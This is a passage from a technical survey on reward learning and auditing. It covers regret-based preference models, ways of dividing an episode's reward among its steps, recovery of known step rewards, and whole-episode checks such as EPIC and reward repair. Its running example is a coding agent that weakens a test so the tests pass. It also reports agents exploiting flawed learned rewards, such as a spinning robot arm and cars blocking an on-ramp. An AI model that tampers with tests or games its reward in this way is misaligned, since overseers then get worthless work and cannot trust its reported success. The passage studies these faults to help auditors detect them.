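All of this assumes that people compare the rewards collected in each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that they may instead compare how good the decisions were. If every move in a grid has a reward of −1, a clip of two moves towards the goal and a clip of two moves away from it both sum to −2. The usual formula therefore predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, although most would presumably prefer the first.

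Their alternative is to add up the regret of each step, meaning how much worse the chosen action is than the best one available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The stars denote values under the best policy, and σ is the clip. Moving towards the goal has no regret. Each move away has a regret of 2, one for the wasted move and one for undoing it. The two clips' total regrets differ by 4, so the Bradley-Terry formula now predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

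The researchers tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who first learned the rules of a simulated delivery game. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost small amounts along the way. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. The gain is modest and comes from one simple game, but regret did better even though the researchers collected a second round of data only to help the summed-reward model. Without this extra data, rewards learned with the summed-reward model produced policies worse than random movement.

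Using regret means assuming that people can recognise the best action. Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption is less plausible where people lack expertise. Few reviewers could identify the best next command in a long software task.

If preferences do follow regret, the numbers in many learned rewards have a different meaning. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that fitting the usual summed-reward model to such preferences produces an approximation of the best policy's advantage, A*. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

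$$A^*(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

which is potential shaping with V* as the potential. In the grid, the true reward for every move is −1. The fitted "reward" is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away. An auditor reading these values would find the mistakes easily but could not tell that each move has a cost. The values are closer to a reviewer's approval than to a record of where reward arrived.

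Comparing whole episodes cannot show whether people's preferences follow return or regret. If two episodes start in the same state and run to the end in a predictable environment, their regrets differ by the same amount as their returns, so both models predict the same choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the differences between the models also largely disappear when a language model's whole answer counts as one decision. The choice of model matters for clips taken from the middle of an episode.

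Errors in the fitted advantage can have large effects even when they are too small for an auditor to notice at any one step. The best action in each state should have a value of exactly 0, but a network might give 0.01 or −0.01. An agent that adds these values up could then circle forever to collect small gains, or end the task early to avoid small losses. The 2023 paper compared this approach with choosing the highest-valued action in each state. Across 1,080 runs in small grid worlds with artificial preferences, performance differed in 75. In 73 of these, the highest total reward around any loop correctly predicted which approach did better.

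People's judgements also depend on their instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got people to follow either model closely by showing them the relevant calculations or by training them. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models and settings. For one of the models, the training did not carry over to a new game, possibly because the task was too tiring. The researchers also consider a model in which people judge how much a clip improved the expected result, luck included. A coding agent that reruns an unreliable test until it passes might score well under that model but badly under regret. Anyone interpreting a reward's step values should therefore find out what its labellers were asked to judge.

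### When the model outputs only a total

When a reward model scores whole transcripts, the division among steps depends first on the choice of attribution method. The earlier reward model, which gives no weight to passing tests after tampering, assigned scores of 0.35 with neither the edit (step 4) nor the passing tests (step 5), 0.40 with only the edit, 0.80 with only the passing tests, and 0.40 with both.

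| Method | Step 4: weakens a test | Step 5: tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix difference | 0.05 | 0 |
| Removing one step from the full transcript | −0.40 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −0.175 | 0.225 |

All three rows correctly summarize the same four scores, yet they differ even on whether the edit helped. Requiring the credits to add up to the total change of 0.05 rules out only the middle row. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a particular list of fairness rules, but someone still has to choose those rules and decide what removing a step means.

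The second choice is the baseline, which is what a method compares each step with. Changing the baseline can change the sign of a step's credit even when the reward is a simple sum. Suppose a reward deducts 0.01 for every file that a step changes, and one step changes three files. The step's credit is −0.03 if the baseline is changing nothing, but 0.02 if the baseline is a typical step that changes five files. An auditor looking for excessive editing would probably want the first figure, while an engineer comparing the step with the agent's usual behaviour might want the second.

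Shapley values also depend on what counts as one step. If a repair needs three edits and earns 1 only when all three are present, each edit gets 1/3. If the agent makes two of the edits with one command, there are only two steps and each gets 1/2, so the third edit gains credit although neither the repair nor the reward has changed. With prefix differences, a combined step always gets the sum of its parts' credit, so combining steps doesn't change the credit of the others, but it still hides which part earned the credit.

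Methods based on expected return, including RUDDER's differences in action value, also depend on the policy. Suppose that two agents produce the same four-step episode, which earns 1 at the end. One agent's chances of success at the start and after each of the first three steps are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, so its expected return changes by 0.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1 over the four steps. The other agent's chances are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, so its expected return changes by 0, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Both sets of changes are shaped versions of the same reward, with each agent's chance of success as the potential. A step's credit can therefore change during training because the agent has improved, even if the reward model stays the same.

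### When a step has no value of its own

In the tampering example, passing tests raise the score by 0.45 if the earlier steps were honest and by 0 if the agent weakened a test, so "tests pass" has no single value. The reward depends on history, meaning that the current situation and action alone don't determine a step's value. Many sensible rewards work this way. Asking permission to delete a file is useful before the deletion and nearly worthless afterwards, and a penalty for repeating a command depends on what the agent has already run.

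A method that fits one reward to each kind of action has to compromise when the right reward differs between situations. If half the episodes in the data involved tampering, least squares could assign passing tests a reward of about 0.225, which is wrong both with and without tampering. The fit might still predict the average score well, so checking that prediction would not reveal the error.

One solution is to include the whole history in the state. Each step then has a definite place, but its value is specific to the exact steps that came before it. Long transcripts rarely share more than their openings, so there may be no second example to check that value against. Every prefix can also have its own potential, which creates the freedom described earlier. Skalse and colleagues mention history-dependent rewards as a source of further ambiguity and leave analysing them to future work.

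Comparing fragments is also less helpful here, since a labeller who sees only the passing tests would approve of them. Comparisons can identify the reward only if the labeller sees all the history it depends on, which in a long agent task may be nearly the whole episode. An auditor can report both figures, 0.45 after honest work and 0 after tampering, rather than look for a single value, because the difference shows that the reward model responded to the edit.

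### Simplifying a reward before inspecting it

If many equivalent rewards exist, one could choose the version that is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave call this preprocessing. They search over potentials to find the shaped version of a reward that minimises a measure of complexity, then plot it. The procedure needs only the reward's output for each transition.

One kind of measure favours rewards close to zero and averages either |r| or log(1 + |r|) over the steps. The other kind favours smooth rewards and averages the same formulas applied to the change in reward from one step to the next. The table applies three of these four measures to divisions of the four-step example, using sums instead of averages.

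| Step rewards | Sum of \|r\| | Sum of log(1 + \|r\|) | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.43 | 2.7 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

The confusing version in the first row does not score best on any measure, but the best replacement depends on the measure. The other three versions tie on the plain sum. The logarithm scores best when all the reward is on one step, whichever step that is, and the smoothness measure scores best when the reward is split evenly. In a small environment, many paths pass through the same states, which rules out most of these alternatives. For a reward on whole transcripts, the division could depend mostly on the chosen measure.

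Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid. One reward function gave 1 at a goal square, and another favoured a diagonal path to it. They disguised each with potentials based on distance or on random numbers, and preprocessing recovered a reward close to the original. This was the easiest case, because a simple equivalent reward was certain to exist.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. The researchers trained reward models on artificial preferences and on demonstrations in the same grids. Preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see in the models trained on preferences, but the plots were still very noisy. Models trained on demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Results were better on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Preprocessing made the learned rewards for this task considerably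 simpler, especially when the artificial preferences came from a heavily shaped reward. The researchers judged the plots by eye and did not test whether preprocessing helped other people find faults more easily.

When the researchers preprocessed disguised versions of the true mountain-car reward, they removed most of the complexity and often recovered a clean signal. They therefore think the noise that remained in the learned rewards after preprocessing probably reflects real errors. This may be the most useful result for an audit, because preprocessing can separate differences due to shaping from other differences, though it doesn't show which of the remaining errors would affect an agent's behaviour.

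Shaping preserves the best policy but can make it easier or harder to find, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version. A plot of the simplified reward could therefore look harmless even when the original reward causes an imperfect learning algorithm to produce bad behaviour.

Jenner and colleagues offer a stricter rule that selects exactly one reward from each family of shaped versions. It picks the version with the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards, so the result depends on each transition's weight. In the four-step example with the total fixed at 1, equal weights give every step 0.25. Doubling the last step's weight gives about 0.29 to each of the first three steps and 0.14 to the last. The rule is also useful for distance measures that ignore shaping.

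## How accurately do these methods recover step rewards that are already known?

In a simulated task, researchers can directly check how a method divides an episode's total reward among its steps. They write a rule that rewards each step, give the method only the total for each episode, and compare the step rewards it produces with the real ones. Many sets of step rewards fit any single total, but in a small task, totals from thousands of overlapping episodes can narrow the possibilities.

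Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, ran a test of this kind on rewards that depend on history. The total reward for each trajectory came from programmed rules, not human judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most work assumed that people add up independent rewards for each state and action, and lists the 2022 paper among the few exceptions.

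### Five tasks and four models

In the Key task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps. Each step inside a treasure zone earns 1, but only if the agent has already collected a key from another zone. The reward model's input includes the agent's position but does not directly show whether the agent has the key, so the same position can earn 0 or 1. Similarly, a passing test should count for more after honest work than after tampering.

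Three other tasks use the same square. In Timer, the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step until step 50 and +1 afterwards. In Moving, the zone slides from side to side. In Charger, the treasure gives more reward the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. The fifth task, Lunar Lander, lasts up to 500 steps and rewards a landing craft for spending 50 steps on a pad and then taking off to hover.

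For each task on the square, the researchers collected 5,000 episodes of random movement, filtered to include a range of outcomes. They compared four models:

- **No memory:** a network rewards each step without using earlier steps, and the rewards add up to the predicted total. This is the usual least-squares approach.
- **Total only:** a recurrent network reads the episode and predicts its total at the end. Prefix differences then supply the step rewards, after training has finished.
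- **Step output:** a recurrent network produces a reward at every step, and training compares their sum with the total.
- **Step output with shortcut:** the same network also passes the current step straight to its final layers, so its memory only has to store the relevant history.

The recurrent models had a memory of two numbers because the researchers knew that two were enough for these tasks. Nobody would know in advance how many numbers the models would need for a coding agent's tasks.

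### Good totals with bad step rewards

The table gives the mean squared errors on the Key task, averaged over ten repeats.

| Model | Error on episode totals | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Total only | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Step output | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Step output with shortcut | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The total-only model predicted episodes best, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the model that ignores history. The shortcut model predicted episodes about as well, and its average step error was a tenth as large.

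To see how this can happen, let e_t be the error in the reward for step t. The squared error in the total is

$$\Big(\sum_t e_t\Big)^2=\sum_t e_t^2+2\sum_{s<t}e_s e_t$$

The first term on the right measures the error in individual steps. The second is negative when errors cancel and positive when they build up. Suppose the true rewards in a four-step episode are 0, 0, 1 and 1. A model that predicts running totals of 3, −1, 4 and 2 gets the final total right, but its prefix differences are 3, −4, 5 and −2, with a mean squared error of 12.5. Another model that overestimates every step by 0.1 gets the total wrong by 0.4, but its mean squared step error is only 0.01.

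If the errors in a 100-step episode were unrelated and averaged zero, the squared error in the total would be about 100 times the step error. On Key, that would be about 1.0 for the total-only model. Its actual figure is 0.360, so some of its errors cancelled. For the model without memory, it would be about 1.1, but the actual figure is 7.764. That model's input doesn't show whether the agent has the key, so it tends to make the same error on every step in the treasure zone.

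The step errors look small partly because most positions give no reward. The treasure zone covers only 4% of the square, and the average includes all the easy steps outside it. Averaging over hundreds of routine commands in an audit could similarly hide a large error at a decisive command.

The Key result alone is weak evidence against prefix differences. The total-only model's step error has a standard error of 0.008, almost as large as the error itself, so a few bad runs could account for the gap. The results on the other tasks are stronger evidence.

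| Task | Total only: totals | Total only: steps | Step output: totals | Step output: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 3.151 | 101.8 | 7.313 | 0.263 |
| Moving | 13.04 | 3.033 | 11.13 | 0.069 |
| Charger | 0.689 | 0.037 | 0.628 | 0.005 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.416 | 0.00120 | 1.223 | 0.00009 |

On Timer, the total-only model's error was less than half the other model's on episodes but nearly 400 times as large on steps. True rewards in Timer and Moving stay between −1 and 1, so assigning zero to every step would give an error of at most 1. Prefix differences did worse than that on both tasks. The Timer results varied greatly between runs, but the gaps on Moving and Lunar Lander are several times their standard errors.

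The Lunar Lander figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of both models. Early and colleagues divided the rewards by 100 for training and reported only the five of ten runs with the lowest step error. Someone who had only total rewards could not choose runs that way, although most of the discarded runs also predicted the total noticeably poorly.

Training explains much of the difference between the models. The total-only network is trained only on its final prediction, so nothing corrects its earlier running totals. In the tasks on the square, it also never gets a label for an episode shorter than 100 steps. The step-output network calculates its prediction from every step reward, so correcting an error in the total also adjusts the step rewards. This doesn't guarantee that it divides the total correctly among the steps, but it worked much better here.

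RED could have the same problem, although a large language model may handle partial text better than a small network trained from scratch.

Some simpler tests gave a similar result. In one, an item's value counted only while a hidden switch was in the right position, and some items flipped the switch. The total-only model predicted totals better than the model without memory but recovered the individual rewards less accurately.

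### Wrong labels

To simulate unreliable labelling, the researchers swapped totals between episodes for up to half of the data. Errors generally grew with the share of swapped labels, and errors in totals grew more smoothly than errors in steps. The shortcut model usually remained the most accurate. On every measure except step error in Timer, at least 30% of its labels had to be wrong before it was as inaccurate as the model without memory trained on perfect labels. These tests used three repeats and left out Lunar Lander because training on it took too long.

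Random swaps matter less when the labels come from a fixed reward model, which can give a transcript the same score every time. A faulty reward model makes consistent mistakes, such as always giving high scores to tampered episodes that pass their tests. An auditor would want the decomposition to reproduce such a mistake so it shows up at a particular step. The 2022 experiments did not test this because their hidden rewards were the intended ones.

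Real labels differ in other ways too. Early and colleagues point out that people find it easier to compare episodes than to give exact totals, and can label only a small share of the data. Training on comparisons would require a different loss.

### Testing the model with hand-written episodes

A model with low average error on test episodes may still fail in rare situations, so the researchers also wrote probe episodes by hand. For each task, they ran these episodes through the shortcut model that had recovered step rewards best and tracked how the two numbers in its memory changed.

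In Charger, the model's memory followed the true charge level in probes that included an ideal run, a run that kept charging after the charge was full, and one that moved in and out of the charging zone. In Timer, the model placed the switch from negative to positive reward at about the right moment, though it spread the change over two steps.

In a probe of the Key task, the agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed there until the end. The model's memory gradually drifted from the region for "in the zone without the key" to the region for "in the zone with the key", as if the agent had collected the key. An agent could exploit this fault by waiting in the zone for a reward it hasn't earned.

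The researchers suspect that the training data caused the fault. They had made sure it included episodes that reached the treasure with the key, but had not done the same for long stays in the zone without the key. Time in the zone was therefore a good clue that the agent had the key. The fault appeared in the most accurate of ten models, whose architecture had an average step error of 0.001. The test error didn't reveal it because the test episodes came from the same collection and rarely included long stays without the key. For a coding reward, the equivalent probes would be transcripts in which the tests pass for the wrong reason.

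### A less accurate reward can train a better agent

The researchers also trained agents on the learned rewards and scored them with the true reward. Of the three recurrent models, the shortcut model produced the best agents. On Timer and Lunar Lander, its agents outperformed agents that were trained on the true reward and had access to the true hidden information.

In Lunar Lander, the learned reward favoured the upper half of the hover zone, although the true reward is the same throughout the zone. This error probably helped the agent learn, because a craft that stays high is less likely to fall out of the zone. The agents also received the model's memory as an extra input, which may have been easier to use than the true hidden state.

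### Robot tasks with hidden rewards

The papers on randomized return decomposition and Diaster mainly compared how well the trained agents performed. They could also have measured how accurately their methods recovered step rewards, because those rewards are known for the simulated robots they used.

Ren and colleagues took 1,000 steps from the first million steps of training and plotted the learned reward against the distance the robot moved forward. They describe the correlation as high but give no coefficient. Forward movement is only part of the usual reward in these tasks, which typically also includes a penalty for effort. Their version with the smoothing penalty trained better agents than plain least squares in most tasks, and they take this as a sign that it approximates the true objective better. Comparing each version's learned rewards with the hidden step rewards would have tested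 that directly.

Lin and colleagues came closer by plotting Diaster's rewards beside the true ones for four robots. Diaster tended to give more reward to steps that moved the robot further forward, in a nearly steady pattern. This shows that it found the main source of reward, but its accuracy is hard to compare with that of other methods without an error figure. These tasks are also easier than Key in one respect, because the robots' rewards depend mostly on the current movement.

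*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) measures correlations between learned and true rewards in six simulated-robot environments at several noise levels. It compares types of feedback rather than ways of dividing an episode's total, so it does not show how accurately those ways of dividing the total recover known step rewards.

### Language agents have no answer key

Later work on language agents is harder to check because the tasks rarely come with true step rewards. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that when a model predicts what a different action would have been worth, the run contains no reference for measuring the error. Shah had to construct artificial episodes to check Causal Agent Replay against known causes. For real episodes, researchers usually have to estimate the reference from reruns.

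Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth* (not the Zhang who wrote the survey of credit assignment), tested how reliable such a reference is in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where a verifier decides whether the agent succeeded. Zhang tried the original action and four alternatives at each of 172 steps from 43 episodes, and let a 7-billion-parameter agent finish the task 16 times after each action. The effect of a step was the success rate with the original action minus the average for the alternatives. Repeating everything with new random seeds brought the total to 27,520 reruns.

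The two sets of estimated effects had a correlation of 0.736, but their rankings of the steps had a correlation of only 0.330. With 1 rerun per action in the first set instead of 16, both correlations were 0.236. The gap at 16 reruns probably arose because a few large effects appeared in both sets, while most steps made so little difference that chance decided their order. Only 3 of the 172 effects had confidence intervals that excluded zero. The rankings agreed better within single episodes, with a median correlation of 0.600, but ties made the correlation impossible to calculate for 14 of the 43 episodes.

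Zhang then compared two kinds of credit with the effects measured in an earlier set of reruns, which had only three per action. The median rank correlation was 0.114 for scores from a language-model judge and 0.019, indistinguishable from zero, for credit adapted from HCAPO. Noise in those measurements may have lowered both correlations. With 16 reruns per action, the correlations were 0.775 and 0.200, but they came from different and smaller groups of episodes and had very wide intervals, so they do not establish that either method is accurate.

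A further test used 30 failed episodes to check whether credit helps find the right place to intervene. At the step with the lowest HCAPO-style credit, switching to the alternative that had done best in the first set of reruns raised success by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. The same procedure at a randomly chosen step did nearly as well, with a difference of 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3), so most of the gain may have come from trying several actions rather than from finding the right step.

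Some benchmarks could provide better reference rewards for each step. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) argues that concentrating credit on a few turns is unreliable when a verifier checks only the final state, as AppWorld's does. It contrasts this with BFCL V3, a tool-use benchmark that checks the stored data turn by turn, though only for actions that change it. Researchers could hide the result for each turn, give a method only the total, and measure how well it recovers the individual results. This would extend the 2022 test to language agents, at least for the turns that the benchmark can check.

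## What do whole-episode comparisons reveal and miss?

People can often tell which of two finished episodes went better, even when nobody knows what each step was worth. Most checks of a learned reward rely on this kind of judgement. Developers measure how often the reward ranks pairs of episodes the same way people do, correlate its returns with a score they trust, or train an agent on it and watch what the agent does.

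### The usual checks

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward gives the higher score to the episode that people preferred. It requires only labelled pairs, and it shows when a reward misranks ordinary episodes. But it doesn't measure the gap between the two scores, so the reward model in the six-step example counts as correct even though it scores the honest repair only slightly higher than the tampered episode.

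A related measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, also handles ties. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where P counts the pairs on which the reward and the person agree, Q counts disagreements, X₀ counts pairs that only the reward ties and Y₀ counts pairs that only the person ties. Agreement on nine of ten pairs without ties gives 0.8.

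The coefficient can help people write rewards by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials when the practitioners saw the coefficient, and in 20% when they saw only the returns. The groups had six and five people, so both figures are very uncertain. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents people would prefer only above a certain number of labelled pairs.

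Correlating returns requires a trusted score for every episode, such as a known reward in a simulator. This check accounts for the size of the gaps between episodes, but the result depends on which episodes are sampled. Suppose 48% of coding episodes are honest successes, 48% are failures and 4% are tampered episodes that deserve no reward. A learned reward that gives 0.9 to the successes and the tampered episodes, and 0.1 to the failures, has a correlation of 0.92 with the trusted score. An agent that learns to tamper every time would still get 0.9 per episode for worthless work.

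Training an agent on the reward can expose that fault, because the agent looks for whatever scores well. It can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but it takes a full training run, and someone still has to judge the agent's behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They point out that it can make a good reward look bad when training fails, or a bad reward look good when its error doesn't affect what the agent does. For example, if people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first and C second, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent will choose C, the worst outcome.

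### High accuracy from the wrong features

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for rewards that pass the accuracy check but produce bad agents when used for training. They used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward, then mixed different amounts of random action into its behaviour to get episodes of varying quality. They used the true reward to label the better episode in each pair.

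The researchers trained the reward models on 52,326 pairs, tested them on pairs from separate episodes, and then trained one agent on each learned reward and another on the true reward. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the agent trained on the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Return under the learned reward | Return under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
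| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The third column rules out poor training as the explanation. The agents scored well on the learned rewards, which rated their bad behaviour above the competent agents' behaviour.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. To find out why, Tien and colleagues computed how a small change in each input would alter the learned reward at each step. The reward rose slightly with joint speed, because fast movement and high reward were weakly correlated in the training data. This error had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the arm spun so fast that it collected far more reward than it could by reaching the target.

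The learned feeding reward favoured a low signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, when it should have favoured a short distance. In nearly all the training episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree. The agent moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head, where the signed difference kept falling.

Extra data did not reliably help, and higher accuracy sometimes went with worse behaviour. An agent trained on a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy did worse than one trained on a reward with 98.5%. Hiding relevant information from the reward model did more damage. When the food was hidden from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent that lacked the same information but was trained on the true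 reward still succeeded 99% of the time.

These results are strong evidence against relying on accuracy, but weaker evidence against comparing whole episodes. The reaching reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it ranked a folded, spinning arm above a successful reach. A single comparison of the spinning arm with the successful reach would have exposed the fault. The test set had no such pair because its episodes came from the same source as the training data.

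### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

Language models show a similar but less extreme pattern. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models from one base model by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They then used each imperfect reward in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the one with the highest reward is selected, and in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward to train the language model.

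To estimate regret, the researchers compared the improvement that each imperfect reward produced with the improvement from using the gold standard directly:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average gold-standard score, π₀ is the original policy, π is the policy obtained with the imperfect reward, and π* is the policy obtained with the gold standard. A value of 1 means that π and π* have the same average gold-standard score.

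Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. A more accurate reward therefore usually gave a better policy, but rewards with similar accuracy could give quite different ones. If an imperfect reward were the true reward plus independent random noise, accuracy would determine how much performance suffers. This was roughly true for some combinations. In others, the gold-standard score started to fall as optimisation continued, which suggests that the reward had errors the policy could exploit.

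Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. All ten models shared a base model and most of their labels, and one of them always stood in for human judgement, so the experiment could not detect a fault they all had.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper that Wen and colleagues also cite, finds that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The coding example with 4% tampering shows how this can happen. The average error weights each kind of episode by how often it appears in the data, so mistakes on a rare kind barely affect it, but training an agent on the learned reward can make that kind common.

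*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward that ranks every answer correctly can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy tends to produce. A less accurate reward with wider gaps between those scores can then do better, at least for a while.

The best reward also depends on the model it trains. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four. Their scores correlated well with performance in best-of-n sampling. But in PPO training, results could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, regardless of the reward model's score.

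Other benchmarks have predicted training results less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' rankings on three tests of personal preference with their rankings by performance in PPO training. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes evidence that a reward model's worst results predict training results better than its average does. This fits the robot experiments, where one badly misjudged behaviour outweighed thousands of correct rankings.

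Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, found that reward models and language-model judges were much less accurate when comparing long episodes. They built pairs of tool-using episodes with 2 to 64 turns. Some of the worse episodes were near copies of good ones, with the same tool calls and outputs but a small flaw in what the agent wrote, such as reliance on an outdated constraint.

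*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models as rewards for robot episodes. GPT-4o, an older model, ranked 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Models whose scores were more stable under paraphrasing also ranked pairs better (correlation of about 0.89). Developers can check this stability without preference labels.

### Repairing a reward with whole episodes

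Whole-episode checks have two advantages over step attribution. They measure whether the finished work is good, which is usually what the designer cares about. They also don't depend on an attribution method. Those methods gave conflicting results even on whether the edit to the test file raised the score, but the score itself was not in dispute.

Since the main weakness is the choice of episodes, one remedy is to include episodes from an agent trained on the reward under test. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, build a repair method on this idea. It starts with a faulty reward and a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and repeats four steps:

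1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Collect preferences between its episodes and those of the reference policy.
3. Learn a correction g for each transition from all the preferences collected so far.
4. Add g to the original reward and start again.

Many corrections could fit the preferences, so the training loss favours small ones in particular places:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

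The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is a penalty for pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and the third is a penalty for pairs it ranked wrongly. g(τ) is the total correction over an episode. For a wrongly ranked pair, the loss favours lowering the worse episode's score over raising the better one's. Both penalties fade over time in case the original reward's errors were of a different kind.

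The researchers tested the method on four tasks with hand-written rewards that agents were known to exploit. In a traffic task, for example, the reward was the average speed of vehicles, and the self-driving cars learned to block an on-ramp so nobody could merge. Within the preference budgets tested, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative, including rewards learned from scratch, on all four tasks. The preferences came from the true reward rather than from people. On an insulin-dosing task, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

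Although g assigns a value to every transition, those values do not necessarily show where the fault occurred. Each term of the loss depends only on episode totals, so a single pair of episodes cannot show whether the deduction for a tampered coding episode should fall on the edit or on the passing tests. Other episodes can resolve this ambiguity. For example, if honest repairs also end with passing tests, and the original reward already ranks them correctly, deducting for passing tests would incur a penalty on those repairs, so the deduction should move to the edit.

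### Comparing two rewards directly

When a trusted reward is available for each transition, researchers can compare it with the learned one without training an agent. The difficulty is that potential shaping makes equivalent rewards look different. Gleave and colleagues remove the shaping with a method called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

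$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the terms inside the expectation contribute the opposite amount on average, and the two cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

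$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that are equivalent have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with a baseline that applies the same distance formula to episode returns. In one test, an agent moved along a line towards a target. One reward was 1 near the target, and the other was a shaped version of it. EPIC gave a distance below 0.001, while the baseline gave 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 between the returns. The episodes had random starting points, so shaping changed their returns by different amounts.

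EPIC does not solve the problem of missing episodes, though. A test reward called Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives more reward than the goal does. On transitions from random behaviour, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. Yet agents trained on Mirage got an average return of −30.4, while those trained on the preference reward got −5.6, near the −5.2 from the true reward. Only a mixture of random and expert behaviour visited the faulty state often enough to raise Mirage's distance to 0.397.

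The theory has the same limit. A small EPIC distance guarantees low regret, but the bound is

$$\text{regret}\le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where K reflects how much more often the best policies make a transition than the sample includes it, and ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the reward. If some transition is 1,000 times rarer in the sample, K is at least 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is then at least 1.6 million times the size of the reward. Tien and colleagues saw this problem in practice. Rewards trained on noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards trained on clean labels when they measured EPIC on the reward models' training data. On the states that agents later visited, the noisy rewards were further away.

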